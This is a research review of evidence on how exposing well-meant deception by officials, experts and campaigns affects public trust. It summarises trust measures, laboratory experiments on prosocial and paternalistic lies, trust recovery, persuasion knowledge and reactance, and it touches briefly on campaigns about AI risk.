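# Evidence on Loss of Public Trust after Exposed Benevolent Deception

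## What exposed benevolent deception is and how lost trust is measured

Benevolent deception means deliberately creating a false belief in people to benefit them or the wider public. Most of the familiar cases are private. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives the examples of a doctor who hides from a patient how ill she is, to spare her a depression, and police who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, though they know he did not. Officials, experts and campaigners sometimes deceive whole populations for similar reasons, and sometimes the public finds out. Exposure is the moment when the audience learns of the deception, from the deceiver or from others. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied what happens to trust after exposure, often under other names. Psychologists tend to write of "prosocial lies", while *Benevolent Deception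 in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) used "benevolent deception" for designs that mislead users for their own benefit as well as the developer's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional philosophical definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson loosens the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver does not believe the claim to be true. Under this definition, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces a traveller that it is has deceived her if the bridge is dangerous. Likewise, a campaigner who has no settled view about a danger but announces it as a certainty is deceiving people if the danger does not exist. Even if it does exist, they now hold a false belief about how much the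 campaigner knows.

### Spin, error, changed advice and selfish lies

A city health officer practices benevolent deception by announcing that a germ in the tap water is deadly, knowing it is only a minor nuisance, so that people will boil their water. Spin is selecting or stressing true facts so that the overall impression misleads, as when the officer correctly reports this week's hospital admissions but leaves out that they are half of last week's. If the laboratory mixed up its samples and the officer passed on a false alarm in good faith, the officer made an honest error. If the officer tells people to boil their water on Monday and says on Thursday, after clean tests, that they no longer need to, that is a justified change of advice, because each statement fitted the evidence at the time. An officer who says contaminated water is clean until an election is over is telling a selfish lie.

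Real cases are harder to classify, and the boundary with spin is the most disputed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer illustrates it with a courtroom in the opening chapter of *Why Leaders Lie*, reproduced in VPM's *Excerpt* (2011). Witnesses may not lie, but lawyers on both sides routinely arrange the facts to suit their clients. Yet Mearsheimer also counts it as lying when a speaker uses true facts to imply something he knows to be false. Others call this paltering and class it as deception without a lie. The standard example is Bill Clinton's statement that there "is" no improper relationship, made after the relationship had ended. Under either definition of "lie", a palter meant to give hearers a particular false belief for their own good is benevolent deception.

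Mearsheimer suggests that people forgive spin more readily than lies because listeners can often notice a slanted story, ask what is missing and hear from the other side, whereas a good lie gives them no clue that they are being deceived. If he is right, exposed spin should reduce trust less than an exposed lie. The chapter supports this argument with examples and has no data on it.

Honest error and changed advice differ from deception only in what the speaker believed and intended, which an audience cannot see. When an agency reverses itself, some people will see a correction and others will see an exposed lie. A study of a real reversal therefore measures how people react to what they think happened, and its results apply to deception only to the extent that people believed they had been deceived.

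Lies also vary in how selfish they are. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) separates altruistic lies, which leave the liar worse off, from mutually beneficial ones, which help both sides. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) suggests two possible definitions of a prosocial lie. One requires that the lie was meant at least partly to help others, and the other that helping others was the main reason for it. Either definition settles little in public life, because a lie told for the public's benefit can also benefit the liar. For example, an official who calms a panic with a falsehood may also keep his job, and a campaign that frightens people for their own good may also raise money.

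Researchers call a lie paternalistic when it is told for someone's benefit but the liar has to guess what that person would want. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* gives the example of an oncologist who makes a prognosis sound better than it is without knowing whether the patient prefers candour. If the patient had asked beforehand for gentleness, the same lie would not be paternalistic. A lie told to millions of people for their own good is paternalistic toward nearly all of them, because the liar can't know what each of them would want.

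### Two kinds of trust

Someone who discovers a well-meant lie learns that the liar cares but that his word is unreliable, which affects two kinds of trust in opposite ways. Benevolence-based trust is trust that someone means well towards you, and people rely on it when they lend money or confide a secret. Integrity-based trust is trust that what someone says is true, and people rely on it when they take advice. Levine and Schweitzer built their experiments around this distinction and found that the same lies could increase benevolence-based trust and reduce integrity-based trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophy paper, draws much the same distinction, arguing that a person who lies as a means to a cooperative end may give her business partner reason to trust her in business but also to doubt what she tells him.

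Integrity-based trust usually matters most for a health agency or a campaign, because most of what such bodies give the public is statements. Institutional trust, the willingness to rely on an organisation's word or conduct without checking it, depends heavily on integrity-based trust. It also depends on perceived competence, which exposure of a deception need not damage, because an agency can seem both expert and dishonest.

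### Three ways of measuring trust

The cheapest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Since 1972 the General Social Survey in the United States has asked whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one can't be too careful. *Trust Games and Beyond* reports the common criticisms that the question is too generic and reduces a matter of degree to two answers. A worse fault for studying exposed deception is that a person could stop believing the health ministry altogether but still trust the neighbours, and so give the same answer as before.

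Better surveys name the institution and have people rate each of its qualities separately. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people twelve such questions. Of these people, 57% thought most scientists were honest, 56% thought most were concerned about people's well-being, and 78% thought most were qualified. For their main analyses, Cologna and colleagues averaged the answers into a single index. That is reasonable for a general picture, but such an index could stay nearly flat if belief in scientists' honesty fell while belief in their goodwill rose, which is the pattern a well-meant lie might produce.

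Survey respondents also have no money at stake, which is why economists prefer games played for money. In Levine and Schweitzer's version of the trust game, a player can keep $1 or pass it to a partner. If she passes it, it grows to $2.50, and the partner either keeps it all or returns half. Passing the dollar mainly measures benevolence-based trust, because the risk is that the partner will exploit her. To measure integrity-based trust, they designed a game called Rely-or-Verify, in which one player makes a claim and the other can rely on it or pay to check it. Relying on a true claim earns $1.50, relying on a false one earns nothing, and checking earns $1 either way, so a player can expect to earn more by relying only if she thinks the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

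Trust games are also an imperfect measure, because some of what looks like trust in them is generosity. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran a trust game with 7,236 people in six countries, using samples representative of the general population. Players sent on average 60% of their money, and the best predictor of how much they sent was how much they gave away in a separate game where they could get nothing back. Still, the amounts sent correlated with answers to the standard survey question, which was asked much later in the session and in quite different words. This suggests that the two methods measure something in common.

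The last method is to observe what people do, such as whether they get vaccinated, keep a medical appointment or follow an evacuation order. *Measuring trust* notes that researchers often see behaviour as more objective and less obtrusive than self-report. Behaviour is also what officials ultimately care about. But people also miss vaccinations because the clinic is far away or the vaccine has run out, so a fall in uptake does not by itself show which kind of trust was lost, or whether any was. Some surveys try to get closer to behaviour by asking how willing people are to follow scientific guidance. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the data behind the survey by Cologna and colleagues, describes such items as a measure of behavioural trust, though they are still self-reports.

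### What to compare with what

Studies measure lost trust against different baselines. Suppose trust in an agency is 60 out of 100 before an outbreak and drops to 45 after the agency is caught hiding how little it knows. Compared with trust before the outbreak, the loss is 15 points. If the agency had admitted its uncertainty from the start, trust would have been 50, because people dislike bad news even from honest sources, so the loss compared with honesty is 5 points. If the deception had never been exposed, trust would have been 65, so the loss from exposure is 20 points.

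Comparing trust before the deception with trust after its exposure gives a loss of 15 points, but 10 of those would have been lost anyway. Comparing exposed with undetected deception gives a loss of 20 points, which is the effect of getting caught, measured from a level of trust that the agency reached only by deceiving. Only the comparison with honesty from the start shows the effect of deceiving, which here is a loss of 5 points (45 against 50). The before-and-after comparison can also understate the loss. If honesty would have raised trust to 70, the deception lowered it by 25 points, 10 more than that comparison shows.

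Opinion polls nearly always provide before-and-after comparisons, which can also reflect other events between the surveys. *An anchor in troubled times* compares surveys from September 2019 and November 2020, before and after the pandemic began. Agreement that scientists deserve trust because they work according to rules and standards rose from 55% to 64%, and agreement that they deserve it because their research is in the public interest rose from 42% to 45%. These totals can't isolate the effect of any single episode of good or bad communication in those fourteen months.

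Comparisons with undetected deception can also mislead, because suspicion can reduce trust even when no one is deceived. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI* (2025) describes an experiment on the external displays that automated vehicles use to signal their intentions to other road users. Participants who knew in advance that a display might deceive them trusted it less than participants who did not, whether or not it actually deceived them. If the "honest" group in a study is already suspicious, the comparison will underestimate how much deception reduces trust.

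Randomisation is the cleanest way to get a fair comparison group. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read either that an agency lied or that it told the truth, then compare their answers. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in what they read. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the data of Cologna and colleagues, the standard deviation of trust in scientists was 0.70 on a five-point scale, so a small effect would be a shift of about 0.14 points, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

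Researchers cannot randomise a war or a real scandal, but they can use a natural experiment, which compares changes in trust or behaviour between people affected more and less by a real event. For instance, a revelation might reach one district but not the next. The comparison is valid only if trust or behaviour would otherwise have changed similarly in both districts. It also usually lacks a comparison case in which people were told the truth, so it estimates the effect of the revelation, or of the whole episode including any accompanying harm, and seldom the difference between deceiving people and being honest with them.

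### What a warning is worth from a doubtful source

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why trust in a source's truthfulness matters even when nobody doubts its good intentions. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real and does not know whether her source is honest or strategic. An honest source warns 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. A strategic source always warns.

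If she is 90% sure that the source is honest, the chance of hearing a warning when the danger is real is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. When it is not real, the chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Weighting these by her starting odds gives (0.2 × 0.91) / (0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.19), or about 54%. The same sum for other degrees of confidence gives:

| Listener's confidence that the source is honest | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's belief in the danger after a warning |
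|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.19 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 25% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The first doubts weaken the warning most. A drop from complete confidence to 90% takes 15 points off its effect, while a drop from 30% to zero takes off only 5.

The calculation does not include the source's motive. A source that warns whether or not there is danger provides no evidence of danger, whether it warns out of concern for its listeners or to sell them something. Its warnings are informative only if it usually stays quiet when there is no danger.

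The bottom row shows that a warning never lowers the listener's belief in the danger below the 20% she started with, however little she trusts the source. The model therefore predicts that people discount warnings, but not that they move against them. For her belief to fall below 20%, she would have to think the source warns more often when there is no danger, or something outside the model would have to be at work, such as reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is under threat. Data are also needed to establish how far exposure pushes a listener down the table, whether from 90% to 30% or only to 80%, because the model doesn't predict this.

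### Why the question arises for campaigns about AI risk

Campaigns about the risks of artificial intelligence depend on integrity-based trust more than most campaigns do, because they ask people to act on warnings about harms that lie largely in the future and that few of them can check. They also face an unusual temptation to exaggerate. Director, in *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, argues that officials may lie to the public only if they are justifiably confident that the potential harm is very high and that the lie would avert it, have a large net benefit, and work substantially better than permissible alternatives. Director relaxes the confidence requirement for extreme harms, so a lie with a 10% chance of preventing an extinction-level event may be permissible even though a lie with the same chance of preventing a mild harm is not. Someone who believes that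 AI could end humanity might think this exception permits exaggeration. But the exaggeration would still need a large net benefit, and that calculation has to include how exposure would affect the campaign's next warning and perhaps the warnings of people who never exaggerated.

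## Laboratory experiments on well-meant lies between people

In six experiments, Levine and Schweitzer let participants find out that another player had lied to help someone, then gave them the chance to trust that player with money. Participants trusted the liar at least as often as a player who had told the truth, and more often in most of the experiments.

### Why people trusted kind liars

The lies came from a game in which a computer flips a coin and only one player, the Sender, sees that it has landed on heads. The Sender tells the other player, the Receiver, "heads" or "tails", and the Receiver guesses the outcome from that message alone. In the first experiment, a correct guess paid the Sender $2 and the Receiver nothing, while a wrong guess paid the Sender $1.75 and the Receiver $1. By lying, the Sender gave up 25 cents so that the Receiver could have a dollar. Receivers did not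 know these payoffs when they guessed, and 89% of them followed the message.

The researchers then showed Receivers the coin, the payoffs and everything else the Sender had known, and gave them $1 to keep or pass to the same Sender in a trust game. Among the 121 participants, 56% of those whose Sender had lied passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose Sender had been honest.

The same pattern appeared among 257 people who learned of a lie told to somebody else (39% against 21%), so it does not seem to depend on gratitude for the dollar that the lie had earned most of the earlier Receivers. It also held when the liar made no sacrifice. In a further experiment with 293 people, 59% trusted a Sender whose lie had also earned him an extra 25 cents, compared with 36% for a Sender who had told the truth in the same position.

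These comparisons are biased in the liars' favor, because every honest Sender had told a truth that left the other player with nothing. To separate the effect of lying from that of selfishness, Levine and Schweitzer ran two more experiments in which they reversed the payoffs for some participants, so that the truth helped the Receiver and the lie helped the Sender. The table shows how many participants passed their dollar in the larger experiment, which had 974 people.

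| What the Sender's choice did | Sender lied | Sender told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the other player at a cost to himself | 71% | 66% |
| Helped himself at the other player's expense | 22% | 28% |

Among participants who did not learn what the Sender had chosen, 44% to 49% passed. The share who passed differed by about 40 percentage points depending on the Sender's motive, while lying made no statistically detectable difference. In the smaller experiment, with 312 people, participants were also about as likely to trust kind liars with money (48%) as kind truth-tellers (47%). However, when asked how far they trusted the Sender to return money, they rated liars slightly lower than truth-tellers whatever the motive, at 3.05 against 3.46 on a seven-point scale.

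### Trusted with money but not believed

In their last experiment, with 457 people, Levine and Schweitzer measured both kinds of trust. They told participants about a Sender who, in four earlier rounds of the coin game, had either lied every time, raising the other player's pay from 25 cents to $1, or told the truth every time. Some participants then played the trust game with this Sender, and trust was again higher for the liar (57%) than for the truth-teller (40%).

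The other participants played Rely-or-Verify, a game designed to measure integrity-based trust. The Sender sees a jar of coins and reports whether the sum in it is odd or even. He has a reason to lie because he earns $1.50 if the participant relies on a false report and only 75 cents if she relies on a true one. This time, fewer participants relied on the liar's report (37%) than on the honest Sender's (57%).

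By two baselines, four exposed lies left the Sender about as believable as a stranger, while a record of honesty made him much more believable. The 37% rate of reliance after the lies falls between the two. The first comes from a pilot study, in which 31% of participants relied on a Sender they knew nothing about. The second comes from game theory and is 40%, the rate at which lying and telling the truth earn the Sender the same amount on average. If the participant relies on his report, he earns 75 cents for a true one and $1.50 for a false one. If the participant checks it, he earns 50 cents for a true one and nothing for a false one.

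The comparison with the pilot is rough, since its participants came to a laboratory and those in the main study were online. The honest Sender had also given unusually good evidence of his honesty, because in two of the four rounds the truth had cost him money too. Still, the results suggest that speakers with more credibility lose more trust when their deception is exposed. An agency with a long record of accuracy could lose much more trust than a campaign that nobody has heard of, which might lose hardly any.

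### Lies that rest on a guess

In the coin game, everyone could see that the lie had paid the other player more than the truth would have. Lupoli, Levine and Adam Greenberg ran seven studies with 2,260 participants that compared clearly helpful lies with paternalistic ones, whose benefit to the person deceived was uncertain.

Their first study, with 192 people, used the coin game again, but the Sender's message now decided which of two gambles the Receiver was likely to get. One offered a 50% chance of $1 and the other a 25% chance of $2.25, and people in a pilot study had liked them equally. Receivers rated the moral character of Senders who lied at 3.62 out of 7 and of those who told the truth at 4.94, a very large effect (d = 1.20). When the lie got the Receiver two lottery tickets instead of one, Receivers rated liars higher than truth-tellers (4.54 versus 3.99), though this difference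 fell just short of statistical significance.

The penalty for paternalistic lies was not limited to gambling. It was even larger (d = 1.55) when the choice was between gift cards for McDonald's and Whole Foods, and the researchers had told participants that the Sender would earn nothing either way. It appeared again when the choice was between tickets for a $10 prize today and a $30 prize in three months. In that study of 534 participants, clearly helpful lies brought the liar neither a significant reward nor a penalty.

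Lupoli and his co-authors used the same study to test three explanations for the penalty:

- **Doubted benevolence.** Receivers did not believe that the liar had meant well. A paternalistic lie reduced their agreement that the Sender "was trying to do what he/she thought was best for me" by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale, whereas a clearly helpful lie increased it by 1.32.
- **Violated autonomy.** Receivers felt that the liar had taken a decision away from them. Agreement that the Sender had violated their autonomy rose by a point after a paternalistic lie and did not change detectably after a clearly helpful one.
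- **Wrong guesses about preferences.** Receivers thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted, with agreement rising by 1.33 points.

Paternalistic lies lowered ratings of the Sender's character by about 1.7 points. The statistical analysis attributed the largest part of this drop, between 0.62 and 1.06 points, to doubts about the Sender's intentions, with at most 0.28 points due to concerns about autonomy and at most 0.21 to wrong guesses. The analysis can't establish that these factors caused the drop, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who dislikes a liar may agree with every complaint about them.

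The complaint about wrong guesses is odd because the researchers had varied which prize went with the lie, so liars should have guessed right about as often as truth-tellers. In a fourth study, they therefore asked 223 people before the game which prize they preferred. Those who got their prize through a lie were less satisfied with it than those who got it through the truth (4.65 against 5.49), and the gap was about the same whether or not they had wanted that prize. But people did not value honesty above getting the prize they wanted. Those who got their preferred prize through a lie were, if anything, more satisfied than those who got the other prize honestly (5.30 against 4.75), though this difference was only marginally significant.

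A fifth study, with 528 people, measured punishment. Participants could deduct up to $10 from a bonus the Sender might win. On average, they deducted $1.97 from Senders who had told a paternalistic lie and $1.23 from honest ones. Half of the participants also received a note from the Sender that read, "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." The note raised the liars' average moral rating from 4.31 to 4.74, still below the honest Senders' 5.28, but it neither reduced the deductions nor improved participants' moods. Because the note arrived with the lie, before participants knew they had been deceived, the study tested the effect of claiming good intentions from the start, not of explaining them after exposure.

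The researchers then replaced the game with short stories. In one, a friend claims that the salad is her favourite dish on the menu, when her favourite is the double cheeseburger. Participants judged liars more kindly if the liar had earlier discussed the deceived person's wishes with them (4.54 against 3.99). An explanation from the liar again helped little, making no significant difference overall and raising the rating of paternalistic liars by only 0.19 points.

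The last study came closest to public life. Participants read about a local official who told a community meeting that there was no security threat. Weeks later, it emerged that he had known of substantial evidence for one. Some participants also read, from an all-knowing narrator, that the official sincerely believed people would be better off not worrying. This raised his moral rating from 3.27 to 3.65, still below the midpoint of the scale. Across this and two similar stories, even the narrator's assurance raised agreement that the liars had tried to do what was best by only half a point, from 4.18 to 4.68. No participants read about an honest official, so the study does not show how much the lie itself lowered his rating.

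### Promises, apologies and recovery

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied what happens when people have to keep dealing with someone who has lied to them. They had 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game with what they believed was the same partner. In each round, participants received $6, which they could keep or pass to the partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

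The partner's moves were scripted. He returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round, and participants saw his choice each time, even if they had not passed. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a note falsely promising to return $12. The other half saw the same returns but received no such notes. Before round 3, some participants in each half received a written promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on, some received an apology, some received both and some received neither.

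The lies worked at first. Even in round 2, after the first promise had proved false, a second one raised the share of participants who passed by 35 percentage points. The table shows the changes in this share afterwards, in percentage points, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Round | Effect of the two lies, with no later message | Effect of a new promise if there had been no lies | Effect of a new promise after the lies |
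|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |
| Long run (projected) | −37 | 0 | +8 |

In round 3 the two groups were equally wary because the partner had just short-changed both of them twice. As he kept returning $9, the participants he had not lied to resumed passing more quickly than those he had lied to, and the gap between the groups widened. In the model's long-run projection, 89% of the participants he had not lied to would pass, compared with 52% of those he had lied to.

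A new promise immediately restored trust among people who had never received a false one, although good behaviour alone would have restored it within a few rounds. Among people who had been deceived, a new promise did little to restore trust when it was most needed.

The apology had no detectable effect on recovery in either group. It expressed regret for "taking so much" but did not mention the lies, explain them or offer any money back, and Schweitzer and colleagues point out that a more specific or sincere apology might have worked. Even deceived participants who had received both a promise and an apology rated the partner's honesty, integrity, reliability and trustworthiness after the game at only 2.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.48 from participants he had neither lied to nor apologised to.

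Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", but five rounds of good behaviour in a 90-minute session cannot show that. The long-run loss of 37 points is a projection with a standard error about half that size. Lying also led more participants to pass in the early rounds and lose money, so some of the lasting distrust may be resentment at the loss. A safer conclusion is that people who had been lied to were much slower to trust again than people who had experienced the same bad and good conduct without the lie.

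Averaged over all the message conditions in the experiment, a real partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for an honest one. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the honest partner $6.48, leaving the liar about $3 behind in total by the end of round 6.

People also differ in how ready they are to trust again. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, found that people who think moral character can change are more likely to trust someone again after an apology and good behaviour than people who think it is fixed. A simple message could induce either belief. After a real scandal, public argument over whether the organisation can reform could therefore affect how far trust recovers.

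### Which of these lies a public campaign resembles

A campaign that exaggerates a danger for the public's good is closer to the paternalistic lies than to the clearly helpful ones. The Sender in the coin game knew that his lie would yield a dollar instead of nothing, which everyone agrees is better. A campaigner has to guess how large the danger is, whether the exaggeration will reduce it, and what people would give up to be safer, and some people would rather take the risk. Even if the campaign works, it is hard to show that the lie was justified, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen.

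People who already wanted the policy that the lie promoted may be an exception. They might see the lie as helping them get what they had asked for, which is closer to the case of the friend who knew about the diet, and so might forgive it more readily. However, none of these experiments tested lies told for a political cause.

Information about a danger is also the kind that people least want others to falsify. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Levine of when people think lying is more ethical than telling the truth. About two-thirds thought lying was more ethical when the truth would hurt the listener immediately and be of no use to her. If the truth was useful, or did not hurt, between 81% and 94% preferred honesty. A dying patient may have no use for a grim prognosis, but citizens can use accurate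 information about a risk to decide how to vote, what to buy and which precautions to take.

Jensen and colleagues' main finding was that participants placed more trust in communicators who told the truth without first finding out how it would affect others than in those who looked into the consequences before deciding what to say, even though the latter had not necessarily lied. The researchers' explanation is that people fear harmful lies more than they value helpful ones, and someone who checks the consequences first seems open to both. The preference weakened when it was certain that looking would not lead to a harmful lie. This is awkward for campaigns that have deceived the public for its own good, because exposure may reveal more than a single false statement. Leaked emails in which staff discuss which version of the facts would move people most would show that the campaign was honest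 only when it calculated that honesty would work, and so give people a reason to doubt its other statements, including the true ones.

The lies in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues were selfish, but the results become relevant to benevolent deception if the audience does not believe it was benevolent. Lupoli and his co-authors found this disbelief in response to paternalistic lies even when the liar had nothing to gain, and campaigns usually do gain something, such as donations, attention or influence. Levine and Schweitzer found that people still trusted a liar with money when he had benefited from the lie, but their participants could see exactly what each side had received. The slow recovery of trust after selfish lies is best treated as a pessimistic scenario for an exposed campaign, which becomes more likely the less people believe in the campaign's motives.

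### From two strangers to citizens and institutions

Several features of the laboratory probably make exposed lies look more damaging than they would be elsewhere. Participants knew almost nothing about the other player, so one or a few lies made up most of their evidence about him. A health ministry, by contrast, has issued thousands of statements, and people may have loyalties that lead them to excuse it. The experimenters revealed the lie with complete authority, whereas a real organisation can dispute the facts or blame one employee. They also measured reactions within minutes, before participants had time to forget.

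Other features of the experiments probably make the damage look smaller. Participants who distrusted a report in Rely-or-Verify could pay 50 cents to learn the truth. Citizens who stop believing a warning usually can't check it, so they fall back on what they already thought or on someone else who may know less. In the repeated trust game, participants saw proof of their partner's good behaviour every few minutes, even when they refused to deal with him, and Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured recovery. When a campaign warns of a rare or distant danger, years may pass before an event shows whether its warnings have become accurate, and people who have stopped listening may not notice.

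People also may not judge organisations as they judge individuals. Those who believe character is fixed find it hard to forgive a person, but an institution can replace its leaders and publish its evidence, which an anonymous player cannot do. However, people cannot judge an institution's sincerity face to face, and a new director's promise may sound much like the old one's. Experiments on how people react to presidents caught lying are more relevant to this question than coin games are.

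The direction of the results is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than their size. People can think well of a liar's motives and still discount what he tells them. This finding does not depend on the stakes being small, because it follows from what a lie reveals about the liar. The distrust of lies based on guesswork is also fairly secure, because it appeared in experiments with gambles, gift cards, delayed prizes and stories about friends and doctors. But the size of the effect varied widely with the measure, even within a single study. When Lupoli and his co-authors let people punish paternalistic liars, the lie lowered moral ratings by 0.67 standard deviations but raised fines by only 0.24. People can express moral disapproval without giving anything up, so surveys taken just after a scandal may overstate how much they will change their behavior.

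## Experiments on noticing a persuasion attempt and resisting it

In the coin games, the experimenters showed participants proof that the other player had lied. Outside the laboratory, people more often just notice that someone is trying to influence them, and have to work out how and why. Two psychological theories describe what they do next. According to the persuasion knowledge model, they reinterpret the message and usually believe it less. According to reactance theory, they resent the pressure and may do the opposite of what the message asks. The difference matters to any campaign whose manipulation might come to light, because a warning is harmful, rather than just ineffective, if people react against it instead of discounting it.

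### How people see through a message

Persuasion knowledge is what people know and infer about attempts to influence them, which they use to cope with those attempts. Friestad and Wright (1994) built a theory around it in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* because earlier persuasion researchers had ignored it. They wrote about advertising and selling, but the steps they described could apply to any persuader.

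Suppose a health department puts up a poster that urges parents to vaccinate and shows a child in intensive care. A mother first takes the picture as evidence that the disease can put children in hospital. Then she realises that someone chose it because it frightens people, and she starts to treat it as evidence about the department too. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. Next she infers a motive, which could be to protect children or to meet a vaccination target. She also judges whether the tactic is fair. The picture may seem a reasonable way to get her attention if one infected child in fifty ends up in intensive care, but a trick if only one in a million does. Finally, she adjusts how much she believes the poster and trusts the department.

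People can also reinterpret messages they accepted long ago. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of Instagram influencers, whose followers at first read their posts as a friend's recommendations but saw them differently after learning that companies had paid for some of the posts.

*Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of textbook notes, lists the fairness of a tactic and its effectiveness as separate parts of how people rate a persuader's competence. After a scandal, an audience could therefore think that a campaign was very good at persuasion but should not have used the tactics it did.

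Under the model, people need not become more sceptical. Eisend and Tarrahi note in their meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), that persuasion knowledge has mostly made people resist more and think less of what marketers do, but that findings vary considerably. Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond Skepticism* (2016), dispute that persuasion knowledge and scepticism always go together. They found that thinking about a persuader's tactics can make the persuader more credible if those tactics seem fair. For example, a shopper who thinks about why an advertiser cites an independent test might trust the advertiser more. Similarly, the mother might trust the department more if she noticed that it had chosen a typical case over a more shocking one.

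However, people do not infer motives neutrally. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes an experiment with 102 customers in which sales clerks flattered some before they bought sunglasses, flattered others only after they had paid, and only chatted with the rest. Compliments after payment could not help close the sale, yet Peter Darke, one of the researchers, concluded that people assume the worst about flattery even when it has no obvious motive, much as participants did with paternalistic lies.

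### What disclosing a sponsor does

The largest body of experiments on persuasion knowledge concerns sponsored content, such as a blog post that a company has paid for. Researchers show everyone the same content but tell only some people about the sponsor. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers covering 278,791 respondents. It reported effects as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1. For small effects and two groups of equal size, d is about twice r.

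| Outcome | Effect of disclosure (r) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that the content aims to persuade | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | +0.11 | +0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or act in other ways | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.05 |

Disclosure made people noticeably more aware of the persuasion attempt but only slightly more sceptical, and it had no detectable effect on what they intended to do. Similarly, in the experiments on paternalistic lies, people condemned liars more readily than they fined them.

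Eisend and colleagues also used the correlations between these outcomes to estimate how disclosure works. Recognising that something was an advertisement had almost no effect on attitudes to the brand (−0.02). Understanding that it was meant to persuade lowered them substantially (−0.33), partly because people resisted it and partly because they found the content less credible. Most of the negative effect therefore seems to come from the inference about motive. This conclusion is less secure than the averages in the table, because several of the correlations came from only three or four results.

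### When people feel pushed

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, predicts that people who feel a message threatens their freedom will try to restore that freedom, most directly by doing what the message forbids. In a textbook example, underage American college students drank more after the legal drinking age went up. People can also react when they learn about a threat to somebody else's freedom, though their physiological response is slower. This matters after a deception is exposed, because many people who hear about the manipulative message will never have seen it.

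Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and counter-arguing. They ask participants how angry, irritated or annoyed a message made them and have them write down their thoughts, then count the thoughts that argue against the message. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* reports that studies measuring only anger and studies measuring only negative thoughts gave statistically similar results, which suggests that the two usually occur together.

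In the earlier example of a warning, discounting can lower the listener's belief in the danger only to the 20% she started with, but reactance could lower it further. Reactance could also leave her belief unchanged and make her refuse the recommended precaution out of annoyance.

To distinguish an appeal that backfires from one that is only less persuasive, an experiment needs a group that sees no message. Suppose 30% of that group support a safety law, compared with 40% of people who read a polite appeal and 33% of people who read a bossy one. The bossy appeal was less persuasive than the polite one, but it still increased support. It would have backfired only if support among its readers had been below 30%.

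Most of the pooled evidence on reactance compares bossy messages with polite ones. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Language that threatened people's freedom increased anger (r = 0.21, d ≈ 0.43) and negative thoughts (r = 0.17, d ≈ 0.35). Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (r = −0.18). Reactance did not differ significantly between messages that stressed the gains from acting and those that stressed the losses from not acting.

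Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much bossy language reduces persuasion by making people angry: 0.21 × −0.23 is about −0.05, or a d of about −0.1. This may overstate the effect, because people who disliked the advice to begin with would be both angrier and harder to persuade. A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), covered health messages and 10,658 people. Its results mostly agreed with the theory but varied widely between studies, depending partly on participants' age and gender. According to PsyPost, adding more forceful phrases to a message did not reliably increase reactance.

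A message can backfire in the strict sense, by moving people away from what it recommends. Bessarabova (2010) included groups that received no threatening message and found that a strong threat to freedom had this effect on attitudes and intentions. She measured them immediately, one minute later or two minutes later, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

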